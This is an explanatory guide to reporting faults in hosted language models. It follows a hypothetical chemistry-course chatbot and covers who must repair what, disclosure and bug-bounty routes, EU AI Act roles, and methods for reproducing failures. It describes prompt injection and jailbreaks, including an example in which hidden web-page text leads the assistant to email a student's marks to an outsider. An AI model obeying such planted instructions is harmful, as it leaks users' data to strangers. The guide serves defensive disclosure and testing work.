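# Reporting faults in hosted language models: who is responsible and where reports should go

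## Hosted models and the ways faults in them are reported

A hosted model is a language model that runs on the computers of the company selling access to it, known as the provider. Customers use the model over the internet and can neither inspect nor change it. Most chatbots and tutoring tools are applications that a developer has built on a provider's model. When someone types into the application, it sends the text to the provider and displays the reply. The person who notices a fault sees one chat window, but the tool usually involves at least two organisations, and often also an educator who chose it and gave it to students.

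Suppose an educator publishes a chatbot for a first-year chemistry course as a notebook, a web document that mixes explanation with runnable code, and students use it to put questions to a hosted model. Over one term, four things go wrong, and the reports of them should go to different places. The notebook contains the educator's access key, the secret string the provider uses to identify and bill an account. A student asks about titration, and the provider's service mixes a paragraph of another customer's text into the reply. Another student asks the assistant to summarise a web page, and the assistant follows an instruction hidden in the page's text and sends the student's name and marks to an outside address. Finally, one of the model's replies wrongly states that a certain solvent is safe to heat without a fume hood.

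Even specialists have trouble working out where to report faults. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest providers, had reporting channels, or could not tell which channel applied to which fault. The forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on one run by the research organisation MITRE, and only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. People who do not look for faults professionally presumably have more trouble.

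### The path of one request

The application adds other material to the fume-hood question before sending it to the model. It first puts a system prompt in front of the question. This contains the developer's standing instructions in ordinary language, in this case that the model is a chemistry tutor and should be brief. The application also adds the conversation so far. It may search a store of course handouts and paste in the passages that best match the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Finally, it may attach a list of tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a web search or a program that sends email.

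The application then sends the bundle, with the access key, to the provider's API, the interface that the provider offers to other people's programs. A filter may check the incoming text for forbidden content; this filter is often itself a language model that classifies text. The main model generates a reply piece by piece, and a filter may check that too before the provider returns it. Both the provider and the developer can keep logs of inputs and outputs. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, lists such logs among the ways an organisation can notice and respond to an attack.

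Sometimes the reply is a request to use a tool. The model can only produce text, so other software has to read the request, run the search or send the email, add the result to the bundle and pass everything back to the model. This may repeat many times before the student sees an answer. Besides displaying the answer, the application may use it to fill in part of a web page or to build a command that a computer runs with nobody watching.

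The model receives the developer's instructions, the student's question and the words of a stranger's web page as one continuous run of text, with no secure boundary between the instructions and the material it is meant to read. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in language-model applications to this lack of separation and compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can wrap outside text in markers and tell the model to treat it with care, but the model receives that instruction in the same run of text.

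People can also reach the same model in many ways. Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes, and people use it on a website, through the API or inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Providers told Longpre and colleagues that to repair a fault, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most of the forms in the survey ask for the model's name and leave the other details to an open text box, if they have one.

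### What the terms mean

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. For example, the chatbot has a vulnerability if any student can read another's chats by changing a number in the web address. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, counts a condition or behaviour as a vulnerability if it allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

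Longpre and colleagues define the much broader term "flaw" in nearly the same way, except that the policy may concern safety or any other undesirable effect as well as security. Their definition therefore covers model behaviour issues, which are unwanted outputs or actions of the model that need not break any security boundary. An AI tutor that insults a student for a wrong answer has such an issue.

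Hallucination is the most familiar kind of fault. The model produces a false statement as fluently as a true one, without any attacker. For example, it may recommend a textbook chapter that does not exist. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes misinformation in its 2026 top ten security risks for language-model applications, with prompt injection ranked first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. But this listing does not oblige any company's security team to accept a report about a false answer.

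A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something the provider's rules forbid. For example, a user might present a request for dangerous instructions as fiction, and the model supplies what it would otherwise refuse. In direct prompt injection, the user's text overrides the developer's instructions, as when a student persuades a tutoring model to give a complete homework solution even though the system prompt forbids it. The two overlap, and NIST treats both as attacks by the user. Identifying whether the provider's rule or the developer's was broken helps a person decide where to send a report.

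In indirect prompt injection, a third party rather than the user plants instructions in material that the model will later read. The model then follows them against its user's interest, as happened with the hidden text in the chemistry student's web page. The user is often the victim and may not notice anything odd. NIST also describes milder variants, in which planted text stops an assistant from using its search tool or gives it a pointless, time-consuming task.

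An agent is a model connected to tools that let it act on files, websites or accounts as well as write text. For example, an agent might read a student's calendar, book a laboratory slot and email a confirmation. Faults are more serious in an agent because it can email a bad output before anyone has read it.

### The ordinary route for a software flaw

Long before language models existed, software makers and security researchers had a routine for reporting flaws, usually called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a repair, and the public learns of the flaw when something can be done about it. CERT/CC divides the work among a finder, a reporter (often the same person as the finder), a vendor who makes the product, a deployer who installs the repair, and sometimes a coordinator.

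A student who finds the flaw with the number in the web address first needs to find someone to tell. Many organisations publish a small text file for this purpose, security.txt, at a fixed place on their website. *RFC 9116* (Foudil and Shafranovich, 2022) sets out the format, which requires a contact and an expiry date and can include a link to the organisation's disclosure policy. The file covers only the exact domain where it is published, so a chatbot on a subdomain needs its own. In June 2026 Anthropic's file pointed to a form on HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for others, and was due to expire at the end of the year.

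A disclosure policy is an organisation's published rules for receiving reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that only 64% of 264 AI vendors had a disclosure channel. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a reporter should describe one vulnerability per report, with the steps to reproduce it, and can expect an acknowledgement within three business days. The policy covers technical flaws in Anthropic's own websites and applications, but not the content of model replies, which has a separate reporting address.

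Many policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise but decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise covers only Anthropic's own systems, so a researcher who probes a course chatbot built on Claude would need similar protection from the chatbot's developer, who may never have thought about it.

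A programme that pays for valid reports is called a bug bounty. OpenAI has run one for security vulnerabilities since April 2023 and had paid out on 409 of them by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. So the usual reporting route works for ordinary flaws in an AI company's software.

Once the report is in, the vendor checks that the flaw is real, decides how urgent it is and works on a repair. Meanwhile, the parties usually agree to an embargo, under which they publish nothing until a set date. If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors share the flaw, a coordinator can pass the report on and settle the date with everyone involved. CERT/CC, one such coordinator, typically plans to publish 45 days after it first tries to reach the vendor, unless it negotiates another date with the reporter. It turns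 down some valid reports because they are minor or its staff are short of time. Embargoes leak more easily the longer they last and the more people know. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is a strong reason to bring the date forward.

When the flaw becomes public, it may receive a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that lets people confirm they are discussing the same vulnerability. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and the product's maker often gets the first chance to decide whether to assign one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) do not allow these organisations to base that decision solely on whether the product is AI or runs in the cloud. However, the organisations should not normally treat bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. The rule does not mention jailbreaks, but it seems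 to cover those that get past a content filter.

### Where language models strain the routine

Hosting changes the last step of the reporting routine, publication. With installed software, thousands of deployers learn from publication that they need to apply a patch. The provider of a hosted model is both vendor and deployer, so it can change the service overnight without anyone outside having to act. This is true of any online service, and the routine still works there, but language models add two further difficulties.

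The same input to a hosted language model can give different outputs. At each step the model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the service usually picks among them partly at random. A vendor can reproduce an ordinary bug by following the steps in the report, but may follow the steps exactly with a language model and see nothing wrong. It is therefore useful to know the reproduction rate, which is the share of repeated attempts in which the failure occurs. If the rate is 10% and an analyst makes five independent attempts, the chance of never seeing the failure is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a true report may well be dismissed. At a rate of 50%, the chance is about 3%.

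OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty, for safety problems, under which a report qualifies only if an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent in at least half of all attempts. This rule is sensible for people who have many reports to check, but it is a poor guide to harm. A failure that occurs in one reply out of a hundred will occur about a hundred times a day in an application that gives ten thousand replies a day.

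Behaviour learned in training is also hard to fix because there is no single line of code to correct. A programmer can fix the flaw with the number in the web address by adding the missing check, but the false advice about the solvent comes from billions of numerical settings that training adjusted together. NIST explains that training on vast amounts of text gives a model many tendencies, some of them unwanted, and that providers then use further training to curb the unwanted ones. This makes an unwanted output less likely but seldom impossible, and attackers can sometimes bring the old behaviour back. Methods for making a model "unlearn" something have the same weakness.

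This fits badly with a system designed for separate, final repairs. A CVE record should name the versions in which the maker has fixed the flaw, and the rules for counting vulnerabilities depend on whether each one can be fixed independently of the others. After further training, a provider can say that the bad advice has become rarer, but can hardly call the result a fixed version. OpenAI's safety bounty also favors flaws with separate fixes. Under its terms, a flaw outside the listed categories may still earn a reward if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

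Some model faults do have such a step, though it may lie outside the model. NIST suggests designing applications on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. For the chemistry assistant, that could mean restricting which addresses it can email. A programmer could make that change in an afternoon, but the model would still be just as likely to follow instructions hidden in a web page.

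## What the provider, the developer and the educator each answer for

Whoever can change the faulty part is responsible for repairing it. Several parties may share responsibility for limiting the harm, because people who cannot repair a fault can often reduce the damage it does. In the chemistry course, only the provider can retrain the model that called the solvent safe to heat. But the developer can have the application add the department's safety sheet to every question about heating, and the teacher can tell students to ask a member of staff before heating anything.

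This is a working test, not a legal rule, but two large cloud companies start from a similar idea. Microsoft says in its guidance on AI services that security responsibilities "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks", though a provider may hand some controls to the customer as settings. Google's *Risks*, part of its guidance on securing AI, assigns each risk to the people who can put the relevant protection in place.

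A reporter can use the test to decide whom to ask for a repair, but not to determine who owes compensation. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS, has the same limit. It names an accountable party for each component but leaves penalties and liability to law and contracts.

The table applies the test to an application that reaches a hosted model through the provider's own API.

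| Part | Who can repair it | Who else can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training | Provider | Developer, by restricting tools and checking replies; educator, by supervising use |
| Provider's filters | Provider; developer, where the filter has adjustable settings | Developer, by adding a separate filter |
| Hosting service | Provider | Developer, by sending less personal data |
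| System prompt | Developer | Provider, by training the model to keep to such instructions |
| Retrieved data | Developer, for what the application fetches and for whom; the documents' owner, for what they contain | Educator, by reporting wrong or outdated handouts |
| Tool permissions | Developer; user, where the tool offers the choice | Provider, by making the model less likely to obey planted instructions |
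| Key storage | Whoever holds the key, often the developer or course author | Provider, by offering spending limits and quick cancellation |
| Output handling | Developer | User, by reading generated code before running it |
| Choice of users | Developer, for who can sign in; school, for which students use the tool | Provider, by setting and enforcing age rules |

The educator is responsible for the exposed access key in the chemistry notebook. Students already have copies, so the educator has to cancel the key and create a new one, not just delete it from the notebook. If the provider's service mixed another customer's text into the titration answer, only the provider can fix that. The hidden instruction in the web page involves two faults. The model followed a stranger's instruction, which the provider has to work on, and the application let the model email any address, which the developer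 can change.

The developer's earlier choices can also affect how a fault can be repaired. Suppose the chatbot needs access to students' marks. The developer could fine-tune the model, training it further on the college's own data, or could keep the marks in a database and retrieve only those of the student who is signed in. AWS's *Securing generative AI* warns that a fine-tuned model contains whatever personal data was used in the tuning, and that nobody can give a user access to only part of a model. The developer can repair a leak in the retrieval system by correcting the permission check, but AWS says the only fully effective remedy for a fine-tuned model is to remove the records and train a new version.

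### Where the published divisions disagree

Cloud companies have published "shared responsibility models" for years. Under these, the company secures its buildings and machines, and the customer looks after its own data and accounts. The company takes on more as the customer buys a more finished product. For example, a customer who rents bare computers has to secure the operating system, but one who subscribes to an email service does not.

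Microsoft extends this to AI by dividing an application into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. For finished products such as its Copilot assistants, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the full application, including the model, plugins and safety systems. Customers who build on its Azure AI platform share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. Microsoft's training unit *Describe the shared responsibility model* adds that customers keep responsibility for their data, user accounts, devices and settings, whatever they have bought.

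The companies disagree most over prompt injection. AWS's *Prompt injection security*, written for users of Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, makes the customer responsible for preventing it. Like NIST, AWS compares it to SQL injection, but AWS uses the comparison to assign responsibility. Amazon supplies a secure database, and the customer has to write safe code around it. Microsoft also tells customers to address prompt injection through input checks, access controls and monitoring, although it expects the platform to filter harmful inputs such as jailbreaks. Google assigns the risk to both the people who create a model and those who build products with it.

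CoSAI divides responsibility for the same problem among four parties. In its example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get personal data out of a customer-service chatbot's database. The model's provider answers for how vulnerable the model is to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud platform answers for keeping customers separated so that the damage cannot spread. The developer answers for the application's own safeguards and for giving the chatbot access to the personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for deciding which data the chatbot could use and for having a plan for when something goes wrong.

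AWS's comparison with SQL injection holds only in part. Parameterised queries, which AWS recommends, stop SQL injection almost completely by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. A language model has no such separate channel. AWS also recommends removing special characters, but a hidden instruction to email a student's marks can be an ordinary English sentence without any. Its advice to give the application as few privileges as possible is much more useful here. The customer can therefore limit what a successful injection does but cannot make the model immune to injection, so the divisions of responsibility drawn by Google and CoSAI fit the facts better.

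Google's list also has weaknesses. Google assigns four of its 15 risks only to model creators, five only to the people who build with models, and six to both. It makes the builders solely responsible for the risk of a model being overloaded with requests. That suits builders who run the model themselves, but not those who use a hosted model, because the provider controls the limits on its own API. The list also has only two roles, so it has no separate role for a company that hosts someone else's model or a school that only uses a product.

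The fume-hood answer is harder still to classify. Google has no separate entry for a false statement that nobody provoked. The nearest entry, insecure model output, covers replies that an application passes on without proper checks, and Google assigns responsibility for it to developers. A developer can check whether a reply contains a dangerous web link, but checking whether every sentence about chemistry is true would require something more reliable than the model. The provider is still responsible for fixing the fault, and the developer may be able to do little beyond keeping the chatbot away from questions where a mistake could injure someone.

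CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each activity. This could spare people who report faults a lot of trouble, depending on how finely the activities are divided. For an application on a managed platform, CoSAI makes the supplier of the agent software accountable for the prompts that govern tool use, and the application's developer accountable for the tools' connections to data. If an agent emails the wrong person, someone still has to find out which of these failed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) supplements an even finer scheme, which spreads 247 control objectives over five roles. That level of detail can help two companies write a contract, but it probably won't help a student with a screenshot of a bad reply.

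Two smaller items on CoSAI's lists matter more to people who report faults. CoSAI expects model providers to publish and maintain vulnerability disclosures, and users to report problems they notice. If users have that duty, someone has to be ready to receive their reports.

### Models resold through a cloud platform

Many developers buy access to a model from a company other than the one that trained it. For example, they may pay Amazon to use Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. The "provider" in the table is then two companies, one that can change the model and another that can change the service running it.

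AWS's *Security* guidance for its application builder states that all models on Bedrock run within AWS's own infrastructure. If the chemistry chatbot used Claude through Bedrock and a reply contained another customer's text, the developer should report it to AWS first. Anthropic might be unable to see the request. If Claude regularly gave bad advice about solvents, AWS could withdraw the model or add a filter, but only Anthropic could retrain Claude.

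Filters often cause confusion about who is responsible. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, AWS sells an optional filter called Guardrails, and the developer may have written a third check. A harmful reply could mean that Claude should have refused, which is for Anthropic to fix; that Guardrails failed to catch it, which is for AWS to fix; or that the developer never switched Guardrails on, which is for the developer to fix.

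The same product can also behave differently depending on the supplier. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can request a server-side check of risky actions before it carries them out. According to Anthropic, some platforms, regions or credentials do not yet have these checks, so Claude Code uses a separate model to review the actions. An intermediary service between the user and the model can also drop the request for a check. A failure on one route may therefore not appear on another, even with the same model and program version.

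AWS's general framework for customers, which AWS (2026) still relied on in February, sorts AI projects into five "scopes", from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch. A chatbot that uses Claude through Bedrock falls in the third scope, where AWS advises customers to check the legal terms of both the service provider and the model provider. This is good advice, but it doesn't settle which supplier should forward a fault report to the other. Developers can ask before they sign a contract, but those who have already signed may have to send the report to both.

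### Who answers for automatic edits

Providers also assign responsibility in their bug bounty rules, which determine whether a report counts as a vulnerability. Claude Code, for example, edits files on the user's computer. In manual mode it asks before most changes, but the user can switch to a mode that accepts edits automatically. In the May 2026 version of its bounty policy, Anthropic says that other software on the machine may execute files that Claude Code has changed in this mode. Anthropic treats this as the responsibility of the user who enabled the mode, not as a vulnerability in Claude Code.

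There is a good case for Anthropic not accepting every report that its tool changed a file that other software then ran. In these cases the user has turned off a confirmation prompt that would have stopped the change, presumably because answering it hundreds of times a day was tiresome. A tool that edits program files will inevitably change files that other software runs, and only the user knows what else is running on the machine, such as a test program that starts whenever someone saves a file. If Anthropic accepted every such report, it would be paying people for reporting that the feature works as intended.

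Even with the clause, Anthropic takes some responsibility for the permission system. In the same policy, it welcomes reports of ways to run commands without triggering the permission prompt, though it expects many to be duplicates, and says it is working on a broader fix. Anthropic is therefore responsible if Claude Code fails to ask for permission when it should, but the user is responsible for the result if they told it not to ask.

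The objection is that Anthropic, not the user, decides what the mode covers, what the warning says and which mode a new user starts in. The name "auto-accept edits" suggests changes to text, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the mode also approves several commands that create, move, copy and delete files in the working folder. Someone who enabled it to avoid confirming spelling corrections may not have expected it to allow deletions. Anthropic's bounty policy partly accommodates this complaint, since the company may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk.

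The person using the mode is not always the person who enabled it. Claude Code can read its starting mode from a settings file in a project folder. It ignores the setting if it selects the most permissive mode, which skips nearly all checks, but not if it selects automatic edits. An educator could distribute a course folder that starts every student's terminal session in automatic-edit mode. The students would have to trust the folder first, and the program would show the mode in its status bar, but they could hardly be said to have enabled it.

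Defaults have mattered more since Anthropic changed the starting mode. In recent versions, most sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor start in "auto mode", where a second model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. This is a different mode from the one in the bounty clause. In August 2026 Anthropic still described users as responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them, but in auto mode the second model does most of that reviewing. Anthropic shows new users a notice and warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety". Even so, the argument that the user chose the risk is much weaker when the mode is on by default.

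CoSAI's framework is also in tension with Anthropic's clause, because it makes an agent's makers more accountable when the approval step is removed. It ranks agents on a scale from 0, where the software only provides information, to 5, where it acts alone and people review the results afterwards. At the two lowest levels, the user is accountable for what the agent does. Once the agent carries out plans by itself, whether after approval or within set limits, accountability shifts to the application's developer, and at the highest levels the supplier of the agent software shares it.

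Both positions can be right about different parts of the problem. The user can turn off automatic edits on one machine and bears the consequences of leaving them on. Anthropic can change the default, the warning and the list of approved commands for everyone. A report that says "Claude changed a file in auto-accept mode" will therefore fail. A report that identifies a misleading description, or a file the mode should never touch, has a better chance.

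GitHub, the code-hosting company, faces the same dispute. In a post about its bug bounty, it says it often receives reports in which a user interacts with content an attacker controls, such as a malicious code repository. It discusses these reports under the heading of shared responsibility.

### Roles in the EU AI Act

European Union law assigns duties by role, whether or not the person in that role can repair the fault. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines "provider" more broadly than this field usually does. Under Article 3, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even free of charge. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

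The company that trains a hosted model is normally the provider of a general-purpose model, which is roughly a model that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their products. A firm that sells a chemistry chatbot based on the model is the provider of an AI system, and the school that uses the chatbot is a deployer. A letter addressed to "the provider" could therefore reach either company, so the writer should specify the model provider or the system provider.

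Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare and update documentation for people who intend to build on the model. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and help them meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable-use policy, the format and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. These duties have applied since August 2025.

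This gives a developer grounds to ask about a model's limits before building on it. But the minimum list does not include known vulnerabilities or an address for fault reports, so a provider could complete it and still leave a developer unsure where to report the solvent answer.

A builder who sells a chatbot under its own name is already the provider of that system. Under Article 25, someone also becomes the provider of a high-risk system, which carries much heavier duties, if they put their own name on one already on the market, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. High-risk uses in education include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes and detecting cheating in tests. A college that turned a general chatbot into an examination marker could therefore take on a provider's duties without writing any software. The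 duties for high-risk systems start to apply later than those for general-purpose models.

Becoming the provider of the underlying model is much harder. Writing a system prompt or adding retrieved handouts does not alter the model. Fine-tuning does alter it, but under 2025 European Commission guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand pages of chemistry notes would use far less than that.

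### Educators as authors and as supervisors

Course authors publish code that learners run and copy. Teachers and schools choose a tool and give it to students. The same person often does both, as in the chemistry course, but the duties differ.

A course author can change the published code and so answers for its faults, most obviously an exposed key. The author should leave the key out and show learners how to store their own outside the notebook. For instance, according to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code on a Mac keeps keys in the system's password store where it can. Mistakes in output handling are easier to miss. A notebook that runs the model's reply as a command may work well on the author's laptop, but a learner may later copy those lines into a public website, where a stranger can influence the reply. An author who labels such code "for demonstration only" is still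 teaching an unsafe method, even though the label warns learners.

Correcting course material also takes longer than correcting a hosted service. When an author corrects a notebook, last year's students still have the old version, and some will have built projects on it. The author cannot recall those copies but can announce the fault where learners first found the material and describe the lines they need to replace.

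Teachers and schools answer for which tool they choose, whether students are old enough to use it, what student data goes into it and how staff supervise its use. Some of the cloud companies' guidance for businesses also applies to schools. Microsoft counts user training and acceptable-use rules among the customer's security responsibilities, because what people type strongly affects what the system does. AWS suggests that organisations consider banning personal or confidential data from public chatbots. A teacher could apply this by asking students to remove names and marks from a draft report before pasting it into a chatbot.

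A company may set one minimum age for its own chatbot and allow other firms to build products for younger students on the same model, with extra safeguards. So a school that knows a tutoring tool uses Claude or GPT still has to check the age limit in the tutoring company's terms.

England's Department for Education publishes safety standards for generative AI products in schools, aimed mainly at the companies that make and supply the products. The standards cover matters such as filtering, monitoring, security and privacy. In the first version, from January 2025, the department accepted that some requirements would have to be met further up the supply chain, but it made the company whose product schools use directly responsible for assuring that they were. A tutoring company therefore cannot answer a school's question about harmful replies just by naming the firm that trained its model.

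A teacher with thirty students cannot read every chatbot reply as it appears, and will not recognise every false one. Restricting the tasks may work better than supervising every reply. Students could use the chatbot to practise balancing equations, for example, but take all questions about laboratory safety to the technician. If the chatbot still gives dangerous advice, the school can stop using it and report what happened. Neither the school nor the course's author can repair the model, so asking them to do so only delays the report, although it may be right to ask them to withdraw the tool.

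### The limits of "not our model"

Developers who receive a report about bad model output often reply that they did not make the model. This is a fair answer to a request to retrain it, but it does not explain why their application allowed the output to do harm.

Suppose the chemistry assistant reads 500 web pages a week that contain hidden instructions, and follows them 1% of the time. It then sends a student's details to a stranger five times a week. If the provider improves the model and halves that rate, this still happens two or three times a week. If the developer allows the assistant to email only addresses within the college, no details go to outside addresses, even if the model does not improve. Leaving the tool open to every address is a design fault by the developer, and would remain one even if the provider released a better model.

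Google divides responsibility for prompt injection between model creators and builders, but it assigns "rogue actions", meaning unintended actions by an agent, to builders alone. The protections it lists are limits on what the agent may do, user control over the agent and checks on the agent's output. Google warns that giving a model more functions or freedom than it needs makes rogue actions more likely and more damaging.

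What the developer knew matters too. If the provider has documented that a model sometimes obeys text in web pages, a developer who connects it to a student's email account has accepted a known risk. Even without such a document, a developer can't easily claim ignorance, since prompt injection is first on OWASP's list. A volunteer who built a free study tool in a weekend may never have heard of it. The volunteer still needs to change the tool's permissions, because no one else can, though people might reasonably judge the mistake less harshly than if a company had made it.

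Customers can hold a business to what its chatbot says, whoever built the software. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. The case did not decide who should repair the chatbot.

The argument also applies less fully to harm that needs no permissions beyond the ability to display text, as when a student reads the advice about the solvent and follows it. A developer can add the safety sheet, refuse certain questions and warn students, but the model may still give a wrong answer to a question that nobody thought to block. If the developer has taken these precautions and reported the failure in enough detail for the provider to examine it, the developer can reasonably say "not our model" about what remains.

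## How to trace a failure to its source and document it

A bad reply can look the same in the chat window whether the fault lies in the model, a course handout or the application's code. The first steps are to stop any ongoing harm and save the details of the request. The next are to repeat the request without the application, add the application's parts back one at a time, and then try a second model. The last step is to ask which boundary the failure crossed and whose data or account it affected. A student can usually only stop the harm and save the details, and should then pass the evidence to the developer, who has the logs and the system prompt.

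### Stop the harm and save the evidence

In the chemistry course, someone has to cancel the exposed key, switch off the assistant's email tool and tell students to ignore the advice about the solvent. A cancelled key stops working within a few seconds, according to OpenAI's *API Overview*. Switching off the email tool is better than deleting the whole chatbot, because deleting it may destroy the conversations and logs needed to explain the failure.

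The finder should then save the time and time zone, the exact model version, the settings and the full input. One important setting is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each piece of text. The full input means everything the application sent to the model. The finder should save all of it because the student's question alone may not reproduce the failure.

Some model names always point to the newest version, so the same name can refer to a different model next month. OpenAI recommends that developers use pinned versions, which stay fixed, because behaviour can change from one version to the next. It also gives every API request a unique identifier for troubleshooting and advises developers to log it. Developers can add their own identifier, which helps if the connection fails before a reply arrives. Ordinary users sometimes have an equivalent. Microsoft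 asks researchers in its *Copilot Bounty Program* to include the conversation's identifier in their report, and they can get it by typing "/id" into the chat.

A screen recording is worth keeping, but it can't replace these details. In 2024, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* described well-written reports with clear videos of faults that staff could not reproduce. Closely related models may respond differently, and a fault can disappear and return as the company adjusts a model. When staff saw nothing wrong, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the fault appeared once in a hundred attempts. Even so, about one in six of the roughly 140 reports Google received on generative AI that year led to a fix or safeguard, about the same share as in its bounty programme overall.

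### Limits on testing

Testers should work only on systems they have permission to test, using their own accounts and as little data as possible. To investigate the hidden instruction, for example, a tester could create an account for an invented student with invented marks, put the instruction on a private web page, and have the stolen data sent to the tester's own address. Planting the same text on a public forum could affect every assistant that reads it. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers to set up a personal test account and, if possible, include "MSOBB" in its name to mark it as a security research account.

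Testers need separate permission to test connected services. OpenAI accepts some reports about MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, but testers have to follow the terms of any third party whose service they touch. They therefore can't test the college's live email system unless the college agrees.

If another person's data appears, the tester should stop, keep only what the provider needs to find the request, and report it. Testing further could expose more people. Nobody should save or attach sexual imagery of children, whether real or generated. Possessing it may be a crime even for someone who wants to report it, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give any guidance on this. Anyone who finds such material should contact the authority that handles it in their country.

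### Rebuild the request piece by piece

The developer first sends the student's question straight to the model through the API, without the system prompt, handouts or tools. The provider's chat website is a poor substitute because it may add its own instructions and tools. The test should use the same model version and settings as the original request, and the same cloud platform if the application reaches the model through one. Each attempt should start a new conversation so that earlier replies don't influence later ones.

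The developer then restores the system prompt, the retrieved data and the tools one at a time, repeating the test after each. Suppose the bare question about the solvent produces dangerous advice in 2 of 50 attempts. The count is 3 with the system prompt restored, and 31 once the retrieved handout is added. The handout is then the main problem, perhaps because it dates from before the department changed its rules. The provider still has a smaller fault to fix, since the model sometimes gives the bad advice without the handout.

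Testing tools takes more care, because a test that sends real emails can cause the harm under investigation. The developer can replace the email tool with a dummy that records the model's calls without sending anything. The developer can then test the real tool without the model. If an ordinary script can make the tool email an outside test address, its permissions are too wide, whichever model the application uses.

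Some faults occur only when two parts of the input are combined. For example, an instruction to be brief and a long handout may each do no harm alone, but together they may lead the model to leave out the handout's warning. If adding parts one by one doesn't clearly show the cause, the developer can start from the complete input and remove one part at a time. If the complete input never reproduces the fault outside the application, the saved copy may be missing something, or the application may have changed the model's reply before displaying it.

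Next, the developer sends the same input to another provider's model. If both models fail at similar rates, the input is worth checking, though the models may share a weakness. If only the original model fails, that suggests the fault is in that model.

The last question is which boundary the failure crossed. A student who persuades the tutor to write a rude poem in a private chat has affected nobody else. If the same trick reveals another student's marks, the application has a security vulnerability. Similarly, under its Copilot bounty, Microsoft does not normally reward prompt injection unless it affects the security of someone other than the attacker.

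### How often the failure happens

A result such as 31 out of 50 is an estimate, and another 50 attempts would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical method, gives a range of underlying rates that fit the count. If the failure occurs in a share p of n attempts, the two ends of the range are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If many testers used the method, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

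The range matters when a report has to meet a threshold, such as the 50% in OpenAI's safety bounty. If a tester hijacks an agent in 6 of 10 attempts, p is 0.6 and n is 10, so the formula gives (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. The true rate could easily be below half. Even if the attack worked only 40% of the time, about one in six such tests would produce six or more successes. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%, which is much better evidence that the attack meets the threshold. OpenAI's announcement sets no minimum number of attempts, so testers should state how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

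The same arithmetic applies when a test finds no failures. Zero failures in 10 attempts is compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, and zero in 100 with a rate of nearly 4%. A tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred fault at least once. A developer who calls the model directly ten times and sees no bad advice therefore can't rule out a fault in the model.

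Testers can also mislead themselves, so they should decide before they start how many attempts to make and what counts as a failure, and they should count every attempt. Someone who tries twenty versions of a hidden instruction and reports the most successful has probably picked one whose success was partly luck. A fresh set of attempts with that version will give a fairer estimate of its success rate.

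A rare failure can still be serious. If a provider's service gives one customer's text to another even once in a million requests, it has breached someone's privacy. The provider may be able to confirm the breach from the request identifier without reproducing it.

### Where the four failures go

The report of the exposed key goes to the course author, and nobody needs to test the model first. A student who finds the key should not use it, because any request would run on the author's account. The developer is at fault instead if the key is in code that the application sends to students' browsers, a practice OpenAI warns against. If the key still works an hour after the author cancelled it, the provider has a fault to fix. OpenAI's bug bounty also accepted reports of exposed API keys when it opened in 2023, according to TechTarget, so it may be worth contacting the provider if the author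 does not answer.

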